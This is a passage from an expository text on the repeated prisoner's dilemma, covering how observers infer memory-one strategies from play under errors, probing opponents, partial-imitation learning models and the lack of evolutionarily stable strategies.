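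Sometimes no set of opponents, however varied, would let Carol identify Alice's strategy. *Representing Strategies* (2016) defines two strategies as play-equivalent at some point in a game if they allow exactly the same continuations, whatever the other players do. Suppose that Alice makes no errors, opens with D, and has 0 as her last two digits. She defects after each of her own defections, so she never cooperates. The situations that her first two digits cover therefore never arise, because an opponent controls only its own moves. AllD, Grim, [0, 1, 0, 0] and [1, 1, 0, 0] all produce this behaviour if they open with D.

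### How often each situation arises

Errors remove this barrier in principle. If any player can make a mistake, every situation has some chance of arising, so an observer can eventually tell apart any two of the sixteen memory-one strategies. The important question is then how long the observer must watch.

Two Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players with an error rate ε of 0.01 both intend to cooperate after a round in which they made the same move. After a mismatched round, in which one cooperated and the other defected, both intend to defect. Since they always intend the same move, a mismatched round happens only when exactly one of them errs, which has probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98 per cent. Mutual defection nearly always follows a mismatched round, but in rare cases it happens because both players err when they intend to cooperate. It therefore occurs in 0.0198 × 0.9801 + 0.9802 × 0.0001,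 or 1.95 per cent, of rounds. Mutual cooperation occurs in the other 96.07 per cent.

Kim and colleagues did this calculation for all sixteen strategies, each playing against itself. For each strategy, they calculated the probabilities of moving between the four situations and found the one set of shares that stays the same from round to round. These are the shares of rounds spent in each situation over a very long game, and also the shares of pairs an observer would find in each situation when looking at many pairs at the same moment. The table gives the leading term of each share for small ε.

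| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat, [0, 0, 1, 1], [0, 1, 0, 1], [1, 1, 0, 0] | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| [0, 0, 1, 0], [0, 1, 0, 0] | ε/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| [1, 0, 1, 1], [1, 1, 0, 1] | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | ε/2 |
| [0, 0, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1, 1] | 1/2 | ε | ε | 1/2 |
| AllD | ε² | ε | ε | 1 |
| [0, 1, 1, 0] | 2ε | ε | ε | 1 |
| Grim | ε/2 | ε | ε | 1 |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 1 | ε | ε | 2ε |
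| [1, 1, 1, 0] | 1 | ε | ε | ε/2 |
| AllC | 1 | ε | ε | ε² |

### Which strategies an observer can identify

How much an agent's moves reveal about its strategy depends mostly on the strategy's two middle digits, which give the replies of the cooperator and the defector after a mismatched round. In the first eight strategies of the table these digits differ, so the two players again intend different moves and one mismatched round leads to another. Half of all rounds end up mismatched, and an observer soon sees both replies. Kim and colleagues conclude that a modest number of observations is enough to identify any of these eight strategies.

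An agent's moves can reveal its strategy even when one situation is rare. Mutual cooperation hardly ever occurs among players of [0, 0, 1, 0], so an observer may never see how they reply to it. But if they replied by cooperating, their strategy would be Tit-for-Tat, and they would both cooperate in a quarter of all rounds. The observer can therefore infer from the rarity of mutual cooperation that the first digit is 0.

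When a strategy's two middle digits are equal, a mismatch between its players lasts one round. Players of [0, 0, 0, 1] and [0, 1, 1, 1] alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the two strategies differ only in what follows a slip, so a short record cannot distinguish them. This doesn't matter to someone choosing how to play against them, because AllD earns the most against both. It earns about one half per round against the first and nearly 1 against the second.

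The remaining six are hard to identify. A population of AllD, [0, 1, 1, 0] or Grim players defects almost all the time, and a population of Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, [1, 1, 1, 0] or AllC players cooperates almost all the time. A short record reveals only one of a strategy's four digits, but strategies that look alike have different best replies. Always defecting is the best reply to AllC but not, when *c* is below one half, to Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. Among the defectors, a Win-Stay-Lose-Shift player can exploit [0, 1, 1, 0] players by defecting round after round while they go on cooperating. The rule a learner uses to choose among strategies it cannot tell apart can change which one takes over a population.

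### How many observations are enough

Suppose an observer sees *M* separate pairs once each, and each time sees the pair's current situation and both players' next moves. If a situation has long-run frequency *v*, the observer sees it *Mv* times on average. To identify a strategy, the observer needs *Mv* to be well above 1 for every situation in which the candidate strategies differ.

Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and AllC act differently after mismatched rounds, in which one player cooperated and the other defected. These make up about 2ε of rounds in a cooperating population. With ε = 0.01, ten observations contain 0.2 such rounds on average, and 82 per cent of the time they contain none, so ten observations are usually too few to tell the strategies apart. A single mismatched round would nearly identify the strategy, because two Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players both defect next and two AllC players both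 cooperate next, each with probability 0.98.

AllD and Grim are harder to tell apart because they differ only after mutual cooperation, which occurs once in 200 observations of a Grim population and once in 10,000 of an AllD population. An observer of an AllD population therefore has to rely on the absence of mutual cooperation. But if the players used Grim, the observer would still have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no mutual cooperation in 100 observations. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 600 observations.

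In all these comparisons, at least one of the candidate strategies produces the telling situation with a share proportional to ε. *Mv* is then a small multiple of *M*ε, and it is large only if

$$M \gg \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Kim and colleagues reach this rule of thumb after checking the sixteen strategies one by one. Above this threshold, learning by observation gives the same result as knowing the strategy exactly. If *M* is much larger than 1 but much smaller than 1/ε, the observer knows how the population usually behaves but almost nothing about how it responds to mistakes.

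Watching one pair for longer is a poor substitute for watching more pairs. When ε is 0.01, two Grim players who are defecting take 10,000 rounds on average to return to cooperation, and they then cooperate for about 50 rounds. Over the long run they still cooperate in about one round in 200, but someone who watched a single pair for 200 rounds would usually see no cooperation. If Carol misread one move in a hundred, about half the mismatched rounds she noted in a cooperating population would be her own errors. The players would keep cooperating after those rounds, so Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players would look partly like AllC players.

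People may make errors often enough to make the threshold low. Anwar and Georgalos estimated how often players departed from the strategy attributed to them, and got 9 to 17 per cent for people and 2 to 3 per cent for GPT-5.2. Taken at face value, these rates put 1/ε at about 6 to 11 for people and 30 to 40 for GPT-5.2. But the estimates may include deliberate moves that the listed strategies don't describe, so they probably overstate how often people slip.

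### Errors harm cooperation and supply information

Accidents are an observer's main source of evidence about a player's strategy. They also make cooperation harder, as Au and Nau discuss in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* The table shows both effects in a population of Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players.

| Error rate | Moves that are cooperative | Observations needed to see ten mismatched rounds, on average |
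|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.7% | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 97.1% | 500 |
| 0.1 | 75.6% | 56 |

Slipping once in a hundred moves instead of once in a thousand lowers these players' payoff by less than 3 per cent and makes their strategy ten times as easy to learn. Slipping once in ten moves lowers their payoff much more. Tit-for-Tat players lose half their payoff however rare their slips are, but the slips reveal all four digits of their strategy.

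An opponent's errors also help a player who learns by trial and error. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021), a simulated player faced a Grim opponent and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each move is worth in each situation. When the opponent made no errors, the player learned Grim whether it cared a lot about future rounds or very little. A player who cares little about the future should defect even after mutual cooperation. But without errors, cooperation with a Grim opponent never returns once it collapses, so the player's estimates for moves after mutual cooperation stayed out of date. When the opponent made errors in 1% of its moves, mutual cooperation returned often enough to correct those estimates, and the short-sighted player learned AllD.

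### Strategies with longer memories

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows the players look back one round. Looking back *n* rounds gives 4ⁿ histories, and the number of strategies is therefore

$$2^{4^n}$$

not counting opening moves. Each reply that an observer sees in a new situation halves the list. Carol's one digit leaves 8 of the 16 memory-one strategies and 32,768 of the 65,536 that look back two rounds.

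Rare situations make it much harder to infer a strategy from an agent's moves. Consider an AllC population with an error rate ε of 0.01, and an observer who allows for strategies that depend on the last two rounds. Of the 16 possible histories, the one with four cooperative moves accounts for 96 per cent of observations. Four histories contain one error and each turns up about once in 100 observations. Six contain two errors and each turns up about once in 10,000, while the history with four errors turns up about once in 100 million. So 1/ε observations are far too few to learn a whole two-round strategy, although they may be enough to learn the replies that matter most often.

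Some of the most effective strategies take a longer record of moves to identify. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) studies "friendly rivals", which cooperate fully with copies of themselves and never let an opponent earn more than they do. No memory-one strategy does both, and only about eight of the 65,536 memory-two strategies do. To a casual observer, a population of friendly rivals looks like a population of AllC players, whom anyone can exploit.

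An observer who assumes too short a memory will misread a player's moves. Someone who looks only at the last round sees Tit-for-Two-Tats players sometimes forgive a defection and sometimes not, apparently at random. For a long time, a player who deliberately defects in every hundredth round looks like one who means to cooperate but slips 1 per cent of the time. A memory-one player can't detect an opponent's longer memory from its own average payoff either. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) restates a theorem of Press and Dyson that, whatever long-memory strategy an opponent uses, a memory-one player's average score is exactly what it would have been against some memory-one strategy.

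### Probing, asking and reading the code

Instead of waiting for errors, an observer can learn how a cooperative player responds to defection by watching it play against a defector. This works only if the player uses the same strategy with everyone and if such meetings occur, which they may not in a population where everyone cooperates.

An observer who can join the game can create the unusual situations directly. If errors are absent and the other player opens with C, the moves C, D, D, C are enough to separate four of the named strategies by round 5:

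| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prober's move | C | D | D | C | any |
| AllC | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-Tat | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grim | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | C | C | D | C | C |

A short list of candidate strategies helps, but does not replace the test. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a computer player that assigns probabilities to Tit-for-Tat, Grim Trigger, AllC and AllD, updates them after each move and plays the best reply to the most likely one. However long it and its opponent cooperate, the relative probabilities of Tit-for-Tat, Grim Trigger and AllC do not change, because all three keep cooperating with a player who cooperates.

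A probe changes the relationship it is meant to investigate. Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, point out that nobody can learn to play optimally against both AllC and Grim Trigger in a single game. Only a defection tells them apart, and after a defection Grim Trigger never cooperates again. Suppose Alice is in a very long game and thinks her partner is AllC with probability *q* and Grim Trigger otherwise. If she defects and the partner is AllC, she can keep defecting and gain *c* per round compared with cooperating. If the partner is Grim Trigger, she loses 1 − *c* in every later round. Probing raises her expected payoff when *qc* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*), or *q* > 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, she should probe only if she is more than 80 per cent sure that her partner is AllC.

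An agent that spoils a game while probing its opponent's strategy can start again with another opponent. Chakraborty and Stone consider cases such as an auctioneer who meets one bidder after another from the same pool, where a spoiled game with one bidder does little harm and what it reveals applies to the rest. Their learning program assumes that an opponent will reply as favourably as possible in any situation it has not yet seen, so it seeks out such situations. It finds the best reply if the opponent's memory is limited and every situation can recur. Otherwise it finds only the best reply to the part of the strategy it has uncovered.

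Probing may fail when the partner is also learning. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, construct a partner who keeps increasing how long Alice must stick to one strategy before the partner's behaviour settles, so she never finds out what any strategy would earn in the long run. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, measure how much less a player earns than the best strategy in hindsight would have earned, counting the opponents' reactions to it. In the worst case this shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the player's average earnings never catch up. The conditions they identify for avoiding this include limits on memory, which make players behave similarly after similar histories.

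Carol could also ask Alice what she would do. This requires Alice to know her own strategy, put it into words and be truthful. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, about one in five messages that people sent the chatbot before a game set out an identifiable rule. When chat was possible before every round, only about 3 per cent did, whether the partner was the chatbot or a person. Statements by people and the chatbot about cooperating as long as the other player did were accurate in 94 to 98 per cent of the cases that could be checked. Threats to punish were carried out in only half of the 108 cases in which the partner defected. The messages were therefore more reliable about cooperation, which Carol could have observed herself, than about responses to defection, which she could observe only if someone defected.

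If the player is a computer program, an observer may be able to read its strategy from the code, provided they have access to the code and are confident that the player is running it. For a memory-one strategy, this means reading four digits. A chatbot's strategy is not written out as a list of replies, so an observer would have to run the program and watch. They can start each test with a fresh copy, in any situation they choose. The program's memory still limits testing, because a program that looks back ten rounds has more than a million histories to test.

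Running a program may also reveal less than expected if the program can reason about being run. Kovarik (2024) studies AI agents that watch a joint simulation of their situation before they act. The simulated agents first watch a simulation of their own, so no agent can be sure that it is not simulated. This setup is strategically equivalent to repeating the original game indefinitely, which gives the agents a reason to cooperate. But an agent's good behavior in the simulation, like cooperation in the earlier rounds of a repeated game, may not show how it would respond to a defection.

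## Copying only the moves one has seen

Carol knows only one of the four digits of the strategy that Alice and Bob use. The simplest way for her to fill in the other three is to keep her own replies for the situations she has not seen. Antony, Wu and Szeto (2011), in *Imitation with incomplete information in 2×2 games*, studied populations in which everyone learns like this. They call the rule partial imitation, and compare the learner to a novice at a chess tournament, who can pick up some of what stronger players do but not anyone's complete strategy.

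### How partial imitation works

Players in this model make no errors, so the opening move can decide the course of a whole game and has to be part of the strategy. It is written in front of the four digits for the replies, so Tit-for-Tat is C[1, 0, 1, 0] and AllD is D[0, 0, 0, 0]. Two opening moves and sixteen sets of replies give 32 strategies.

Suppose that Alice plays AllD, Bob plays Tit-for-Tat, and they play each other for a long time.

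| Round | Alice | Bob | What Alice learns about Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | He opens with C |
| 2 | D | D | He defects after CD (he cooperated, she defected) |
| 3 | D | D | He defects after DD |
| 4 onwards | D | D | Nothing new |

If Alice now imitates Bob, she copies his opening move and his replies to CD and DD (the second and fourth digits). She keeps her own first and third digits because Bob never had to respond to mutual cooperation or to a round in which he defected and she cooperated. Her strategy changes from D[0, 0, 0, 0] to C[0, 0, 0, 0], so she opens with C and defects from then on. Exact copying would have made her a Tit-for-Tat player.

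The result depends on a digit that Alice has never used. D[1, 0, 0, 0] and D[0, 0, 0, 0] make the same moves against every opponent, so her first digit could just as well be 1. In that case, copying Bob changes her strategy to C[1, 0, 0, 0], which is Grim.

Even if the digit is 0, she becomes Grim by copying Bob twice. *Partial Imitation Rule in Iterated Prisoner Dilemma Game on a Square Lattice* (Wu, Antony and Szeto, 2010) gives the second step as an example. When Alice plays C[0, 0, 0, 0] against Bob's Tit-for-Tat, both cooperate in round 1. In round 2 Alice defects and Bob cooperates, and after that both defect. Alice has then seen all of Bob's strategy except the third digit, and copying the rest makes her Grim. Copying Bob again doesn't change her strategy, because Grim and Tit-for-Tat always cooperate with each other, so she sees only moves she would have made herself.

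The table shows what four learners become after copying each of three role models once.

| Learner | Copies Tit-for-Tat | Copies Grim | Copies Win-Stay-Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| D[0, 0, 0, 0] | C[0, 0, 0, 0] | C[0, 0, 0, 0] | C[0, 0, 0, 1] |
| D[1, 0, 0, 0] | Grim | Grim | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift |
| C[0, 0, 0, 0] | Grim | Grim | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift |
| C[1, 1, 1, 1] | No change | No change | No change |

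The columns for Tit-for-Tat and Grim are identical because the two strategies differ only in the third digit, which none of the four learners ever sees.

Cooperators who copy defectors get only part of the strategy too. An AllC player who meets AllD sees the opening D and the reply to DC, and becomes D[1, 1, 0, 1]. She now defects against AllC in every round, as AllD does. But against an AllD player she cooperates from round 2 onwards, and the AllD player exploits her as before.

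### The flow equation

Under exact copying, a learner who imitates a *j*-player always becomes a *j*-player, so the equation for a strategy's share only has to include switches to and from that strategy. Under partial imitation, the result also depends on the learner's current strategy. Antony and colleagues introduce *p*(*k*, *j*, *i*), the probability that a *k*-player who imitates a *j*-player becomes an *i*-player. For each *k* and *j*, these probabilities add up to 1 because the learner must end up with some strategy.

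Let *x*ᵢ again be the share of strategy *i*, and let *g*ₖⱼ be the probability that a *k*-player imitates after comparing payoffs with a *j*-player. Then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j \sum_k x_k\,x_j\,g_{kj}\,p(k,j,i)\;-\;x_i \sum_j x_j\,g_{ij}$$

The double sum covers every meeting in which someone imitates and ends up with *i*. The other sum covers every *i*-player who imitates anyone. An *i*-player who learns nothing new appears in both sums, so these cases cancel.

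To recover exact copying, set *p*(*k*, *j*, *i*) to 1 when *i* = *j* and to 0 otherwise. Only the terms with *j* = *i* survive in the double sum, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i \sum_k x_k\,(g_{ki} - g_{ik})$$

which is the imitation equation that leads to the replicator equation when *g* is proportional to the payoff gap. Under partial imitation, *p* is also always 0 or 1. Without errors, two strategies always produce the same game, so the learner always sees the same replies and becomes the same thing. The 32 strategies give 32 × 32 = 1,024 such cases.

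### What partial imitation changes

Unlike the replicator equation, the flow equation allows extinct strategies to return, because its double sum does not contain the factor *x*ᵢ. If a population contains only Tit-for-Tat and D[1, 0, 0, 0], Grim appears as soon as one of the defectors imitates a Tit-for-Tat player.

Szabó and Fáth call dynamics innovative if they can introduce new strategies or revive extinct ones. Switching to the best reply to the current mix is innovative because that reply may be a strategy nobody uses. Partial imitation is innovative in a narrower sense, because it can only recombine what the population already has. Each part of the new strategy comes from the learner or the role model, much as each of a child's genes comes from one parent or the other. If everyone defects after DC, for example, nobody can learn to cooperate after DC, so Tit-for-Tat cannot return.

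Under partial imitation, a strategy's growth also no longer depends on payoffs alone. Suppose a population is half Tit-for-Tat and half D[1, 0, 0, 0], and a player earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. In long games, the defectors earn an average of 1 per round and the Tit-for-Tat players earn 2. Tit-for-Tat takes over under exact copying, but under partial imitation every defector who copies a Tit-for-Tat player becomes Grim, so Tit-for-Tat gains no players.

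Tit-for-Tat can also lose users. Antony and colleagues use the Fermi rule, with a noise factor *K* equal to 1/β, so players sometimes copy someone who earns less. A Tit-for-Tat player who copies one of these defectors becomes a D[1, 0, 0, 0] player. If that player later copies a cooperator, they become a Grim player, whether the cooperator used Grim or Tit-for-Tat. Players can therefore move from Tit-for-Tat to Grim through defection, but they cannot move back.

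For this starting population, the flow equation gives the following final shares:

| Noise *K* | Tit-for-Tat | Grim |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | Under 1% | Over 99% |

At *K* = 10, Tit-for-Tat's share initially shrinks at more than nine times the proportional rate of the defectors' share. Everyone eventually cooperates at every noise level, but the noise level determines which rule they follow.

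### Comparison with mutation

Other models allow for imperfect copying by adding mutation to the replicator equation. Brochhagen, Franke and van Rooij (2018), in *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use*, use this replicator-mutator equation to study how word meanings evolve. In its simplest form, the share of type *i* in the next time step is

$$x_i' = \frac{1}{\bar f}\sum_j x_j\,f_j\,Q_{ji}$$

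where *Q*ⱼᵢ is the probability that someone who observes a *j*-player acquires *i*. If everyone acquires exactly what they observe, *Q*ⱼⱼ is 1 and the equation reduces to the replicator equation. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of linguistic convergence and divergence* (2020) uses a continuous-time version, also with a matrix of mutation rates between strategies.

Brochhagen and colleagues study a problem much like Carol's. Children hear how people use the word "some", but cannot observe whether it means "some but not all" or "some and perhaps all", with the listener inferring "not all". In their model, learners estimate the hidden type from what they hear, and *Q* gives how often they infer each type.

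*Q* has two indices and *p* has three, because in the replicator-mutator equation it makes no difference what the learner did before. This suits a child acquiring a first language better than an adult who already has habits. It is possible to average *p* over all the learners who imitate *j*-players:

$$Q_{ji} = \frac{\sum_k x_k\,g_{kj}\,p(k,j,i)}{\sum_k x_k\,g_{kj}}$$

But this *Q* changes whenever the shares change. When most learners have 1 as their first digit, copying Tit-for-Tat from a position of constant defection mostly produces Grim, and when most have 0, it mostly produces C[0, 0, 0, 0].

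The two models also differ when everyone uses the same strategy. With a fixed *Q* that turns one learner in a hundred from Tit-for-Tat to Grim, a population of Tit-for-Tat players keeps producing Grim players. Under partial imitation it produces none, because a learner who copies someone with the same strategy cannot change.

Random copying errors are a different approximation. In the simulations in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), imitators copy all of a role model's replies with a small random error. They therefore learn almost exactly even the replies they have never seen, whereas a partial imitator learns nothing about those. The mistakes of partial imitation are also systematic, because two learners with the same strategy who copy the same role model make the same mistakes.

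### Which strategies spread

Antony and colleagues started with all 32 strategies in equal shares and followed both equations numerically, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from Axelrod's tournament. They assumed each pair plays so many rounds that only the pattern it settles into affects the average payoff. Players know everyone's total payoff, with some uncertainty, but know only the moves made in their own games. The noise factor *K* affects whom they copy but does not cause errors in play.

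| | Exact copying | Partial imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Most common strategy at the end | Grim | Grim |
| Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | Tit-for-Tat is more common | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is more common |
| Grim's share when noise is low | Close to 1 | Lower, and hardly affected by *K* |
| Grim's share when noise is high | Lower, and hardly affected by *K* | Close to 1 |

The always-defecting strategies spread at first under both rules and then died out. Under exact copying they peaked at about 40 per cent of the population at every noise level, but disappeared more slowly when there was more noise. Under partial imitation the pattern was similar at low and medium noise. At high noise they dominated the population for a time, and Grim became more common as they disappeared.

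Grim has an early advantage under both rules because it earns more against players who tolerate defection. Against D[1, 1, 1, 1], which defects once and then always cooperates, Grim responds to the opening defection by defecting forever, which earns it 5 per round. Tit-for-Tat retaliates once, returns to cooperation and earns 3.

That advantage ends once the defectors and the players who tolerate them are gone. Grim, Tit-for-Tat, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and C[1, 0, 1, 1] all open with C, continue mutual cooperation and retaliate when exploited. They cooperate with each other from the first round, so each earns 3 and none can displace another. Their final shares therefore depend on how many defectors adopted each strategy earlier and how many of its own users it lost.

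The reversal in the effect of noise fits this account. With exact copying and little noise, almost all players who switch adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, even if its lead is small, and this favours Grim. With partial imitation, noise lengthens the period in which most players defect, and afterwards the population contains mostly strategies that defectors can learn. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is one of them, but Antony and colleagues point out that it does badly when there are many defectors. It cooperates with a persistent defector every other round and averages half a point a round, while Grim and Tit-for-Tat earn a full point.

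### Learnability

From these results, Antony and colleagues conjecture that a strategy with a high payoff may not survive if an important group of players cannot easily learn it. They call the ease of learning a strategy its learnability. Their main evidence is that none of the four always-defecting strategies turns into Tit-for-Tat or C[1, 0, 1, 1] by copying a cooperative strategy that retaliates, while some turn into Grim or Win-Stay-Lose-Shift.

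The reason is the third digit. An always-defecting player never cooperates, so she never sees how anyone behaves after exploiting her, and she keeps her own reply, which is to defect. This matches Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players, who also defect in that situation, but not Tit-for-Tat and C[1, 0, 1, 1] players, who cooperate.

Antony (2011), in *Partial information, noise and network topology in 2x2 games with memory*, attributes Tit-for-Tat's decline under partial imitation to the difficulty of observing it in its entirety when players make no errors. That is true, but it does not set Tit-for-Tat apart. Going through the 32 possible opponents one by one shows that exactly four of them draw out every reply of Tit-for-Tat. The number is also four for Grim and four for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. The strategies differ in how often a learner's own habits fill the gaps correctly:

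| Strategy | Other strategies that become it by copying it once (out of 31) | Always-defecting strategies among them (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 10 | 0 |
| Grim | 14 | 2 |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 17 | 2 |

A strategy that is easy for defectors to learn may be hard for other players, so it matters which players are common when the strategy could spread. Learnability also cannot explain the outcome by itself, since Win-Stay-Lose-Shift has the highest count in the table but Grim wins. Antony and colleagues acknowledge that their observation about defectors does not account for the fate of every strategy.

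For Brochhagen and colleagues, by contrast, learnability is a property of the language, and it can conflict with usefulness. A language with a single word would be easy to learn but almost useless. In their model, learners who favour simpler meanings can keep "some but not all" from becoming the literal meaning of "some", but only if there is also pressure to communicate efficiently.

### Neighbours and rival groups

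The 2011 model assumes that everyone can meet everyone else and that learners see only their own games. Wu and colleagues had already relaxed both assumptions. They placed players on a 100 by 100 grid, where each played only its four nearest neighbours in games averaging about twenty rounds. They compared exact copying with two versions of partial imitation. In one, learners used only what they saw in their own game with the role model. In the other, they also saw the role model's games with its other neighbours.

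Seeing more games can change which strategy a learner ends up with. An AllC player who copies Grim after seeing only their own game learns nothing, because the two of them always cooperate. If she also sees Grim play its other neighbours, and they are defectors, she sees it retaliate and keep defecting. She then copies its first, second and fourth digits but keeps her own third digit, which is 1. Her new strategy is C[1, 0, 1, 0], which is Tit-for-Tat.

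Such cases did not keep Tit-for-Tat dominant. With exact copying, Grim and Tit-for-Tat dominated the grid in the long run. Under both versions of partial imitation, Grim alone dominated, and Tit-for-Tat fell to the low level of Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. The averages come from 1,000 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The wider view still left out the games a role model might have played with other kinds of opponent, and near the end most of a Grim player's neighbours were cooperating with it.

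Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Phase diagram of Symmetric Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma of Two-Companies with Partial Imitation*, divided 500,000 simulated players into two companies. A player scored 1 for mutual cooperation, *b* for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the temptation *b* at least as high between companies as within them, to represent hostility towards strangers. Players could imitate members of either company but not change company.

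The two companies turn out to behave like one. A player's moves do not depend on the stakes, and both companies contain almost the same mix of strategies, so each player's average payoff is what it would be in a single population with

$$b_{\text{eff}} = \frac{b_{\text{within}} + b_{\text{between}}}{2}$$

Win-Stay-Lose-Shift was the most common strategy when the average temptation was low, and Grim when it was high. The threshold between the two fell as noise increased. The predicted threshold generally differed from the simulated one by less than half a per cent.

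The payoffs help to explain why Win-Stay-Lose-Shift could come first here but not in the earlier study. Mutual defection now gives a payoff of zero, so a player loses nothing by cooperating with a defector. But the defector earns an average of *b*/2 per round against Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, and nothing in the long run against Grim. A higher *b* therefore makes Win-Stay-Lose-Shift more beneficial to defectors.

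Zhang and colleagues interpret Grim's advantage to mean that noise and temptation make people more hostile and more likely to defect. But players of Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift always cooperate with each other if they make no errors, so a population that shifts from one strategy to the other would behave differently only after someone defects.

### Learners in a world with errors

Errors change the result. Antony found in the same thesis that Win-Stay-Lose-Shift dominates when players sometimes fail to follow their strategy, because it can repair cooperation after a mistake. With errors, partial imitation also gets closer to exact copying the longer learners watch. But a role model who makes mistakes will sometimes play both C and D in the same situation, and the original rule does not cover that case.

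Amend, Wu and Szeto avoid this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Partial Imitation in Noisy Environments* by having a learner copy only the opponent's latest reply. Every *n* rounds, the learner imitates only if she has earned less than the opponent over those rounds.

In the simplest test, learners carry out their strategies without error against an opponent who picks every move at random. The best response is always to defect, which earns six times as much as the opponent gets. Learners who checked every two, four or five rounds eventually reached that ratio from every starting strategy. Those who checked every three rounds averaged a ratio of only about 4.4, because some got stuck at [0, 0, 1, 0], which cooperates only after a round in which it defected and the opponent cooperated.

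To correct the third digit, such a learner has to see the opponent defect right after exploiting her. The opponent can exploit her only when she cooperates, and she cooperates only after exploiting the opponent. The three rounds therefore pay her 5, 0 and 1, and the opponent 0, 5 and 1. Both total 6, so she has no reason to imitate the opponent at the one moment when she could learn the correction. If she compares payoffs every two rounds instead, her total for the last two is 1 and the opponent's is 6, so she copies the defection.

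Amend and colleagues then added implementation errors to games between a "cheater", who may learn but always defects after mutual cooperation, and a "nice" player, who never learns. Without errors, the cheater cooperated in about 32 per cent of rounds. Her cooperation fell to its lowest point at an error rate of 1 to 3 per cent, then rose to half of rounds when both players moved completely at random. When the nice player defects by mistake, the cheater earns less, falls behind more often and so imitates more often. The reply she copies is usually a defection, because an opponent who is ahead has probably just defected.

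These studies of partial imitation all come from the same university in Hong Kong, and all use models or simulations, so they do not show whether people learn this way. A partial imitator who has seen Bob's moves does not consider which strategies could have produced them, even when a reply she has seen makes a particular unseen reply more likely. Kim and colleagues study learners who infer the other player's strategy and then choose their own best reply to it.

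## Untested beliefs and evolutionary stability

A Tit-for-Tat player in a population where everyone always cooperates never has to retaliate. Her willingness to retaliate does not affect her payoff there, but it determines how much a defector could earn from her. A population's stability can therefore depend on responses that none of its members is using.

### Neutral drift and indirect invasion

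Suppose that a population contains only Tit-for-Tat and AllC players, that nobody makes errors, and that after each round another follows with probability δ. Let *y* be the share of AllC players. The two strategies earn the same payoff, so *y* changes only by neutral drift. In a population of *N* individuals who inherit or copy whole strategies, a single AllC player's strategy has a 1 in *N* chance of eventually spreading to everyone.

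Now let a few AllD players arrive. On average, it makes no difference to them whether a share *y* of people always forgive or everyone forgives with probability *y*. The limit on generosity for Generous Tit-for-Tat therefore applies here too, and defectors earn more than the residents when

$$y > 1 - \frac{c}{\delta}$$

When *c* is 0.2 and δ is 0.9, AllD spreads if and only if AllC players make up more than 78 per cent of the population.

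AllD cannot invade a population of Tit-for-Tat players by itself, but it can invade once AllC has spread in that population. García and van Veelen (2018) call this an indirect invasion in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Chance can also lead a population out of defection. Suspicious Tit-for-Tat opens with D and then copies the other player's last move. Among AllD players it always defects and earns 0, as they do, so its share can drift upwards. García and van Veelen add a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and copies afterwards. This strategy loses *c* twice against AllD. Against Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, it loses *c* only in the first round, and both cooperate from then on. With the same values of *c* and δ, it spreads once Suspicious Tit-for-Tat exceeds about 5 per cent of the population. In this example, ending cooperation takes much more drift than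 ending defection.

### Why the repeated game has no evolutionarily stable strategy

Every strategy that does not randomise has the same weakness as Tit-for-Tat. Suppose everyone uses such a strategy, S. Without errors, two S players always produce the same sequence of moves. Let J be a strategy that differs from S only after a history that never occurs in this sequence. S and J then make the same moves against each other and against themselves, so all four payoffs in Maynard Smith's definition are equal and S is not an ESS. Even AllD is not an ESS, because a strategy that defects until its opponent cooperates does just as well among defectors.

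Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, concluded that their result casts doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about the evolution of reciprocity. The result depends on allowing every possible strategy. If AllD and Tit-for-Tat were the only two available, each would be an ESS whenever *c* is less than δ.

When two strategies tie, rare strategies introduced by mutation or experiment can determine which one does better. Tit-for-Tat and Tit-for-Two-Tats earn the same while everyone cooperates. If a few AllD players are around, Tit-for-Tat does better, since it loses *c* once to each of them and Tit-for-Two-Tats loses it twice. If a few Suspicious Tit-for-Tat players are around instead, Tit-for-Two-Tats does better. It forgives their opening defection and earns an average of δ − *c* against them, while Tit-for-Tat takes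 turns retaliating with them and earns only (δ − *c*)/(1 + δ).

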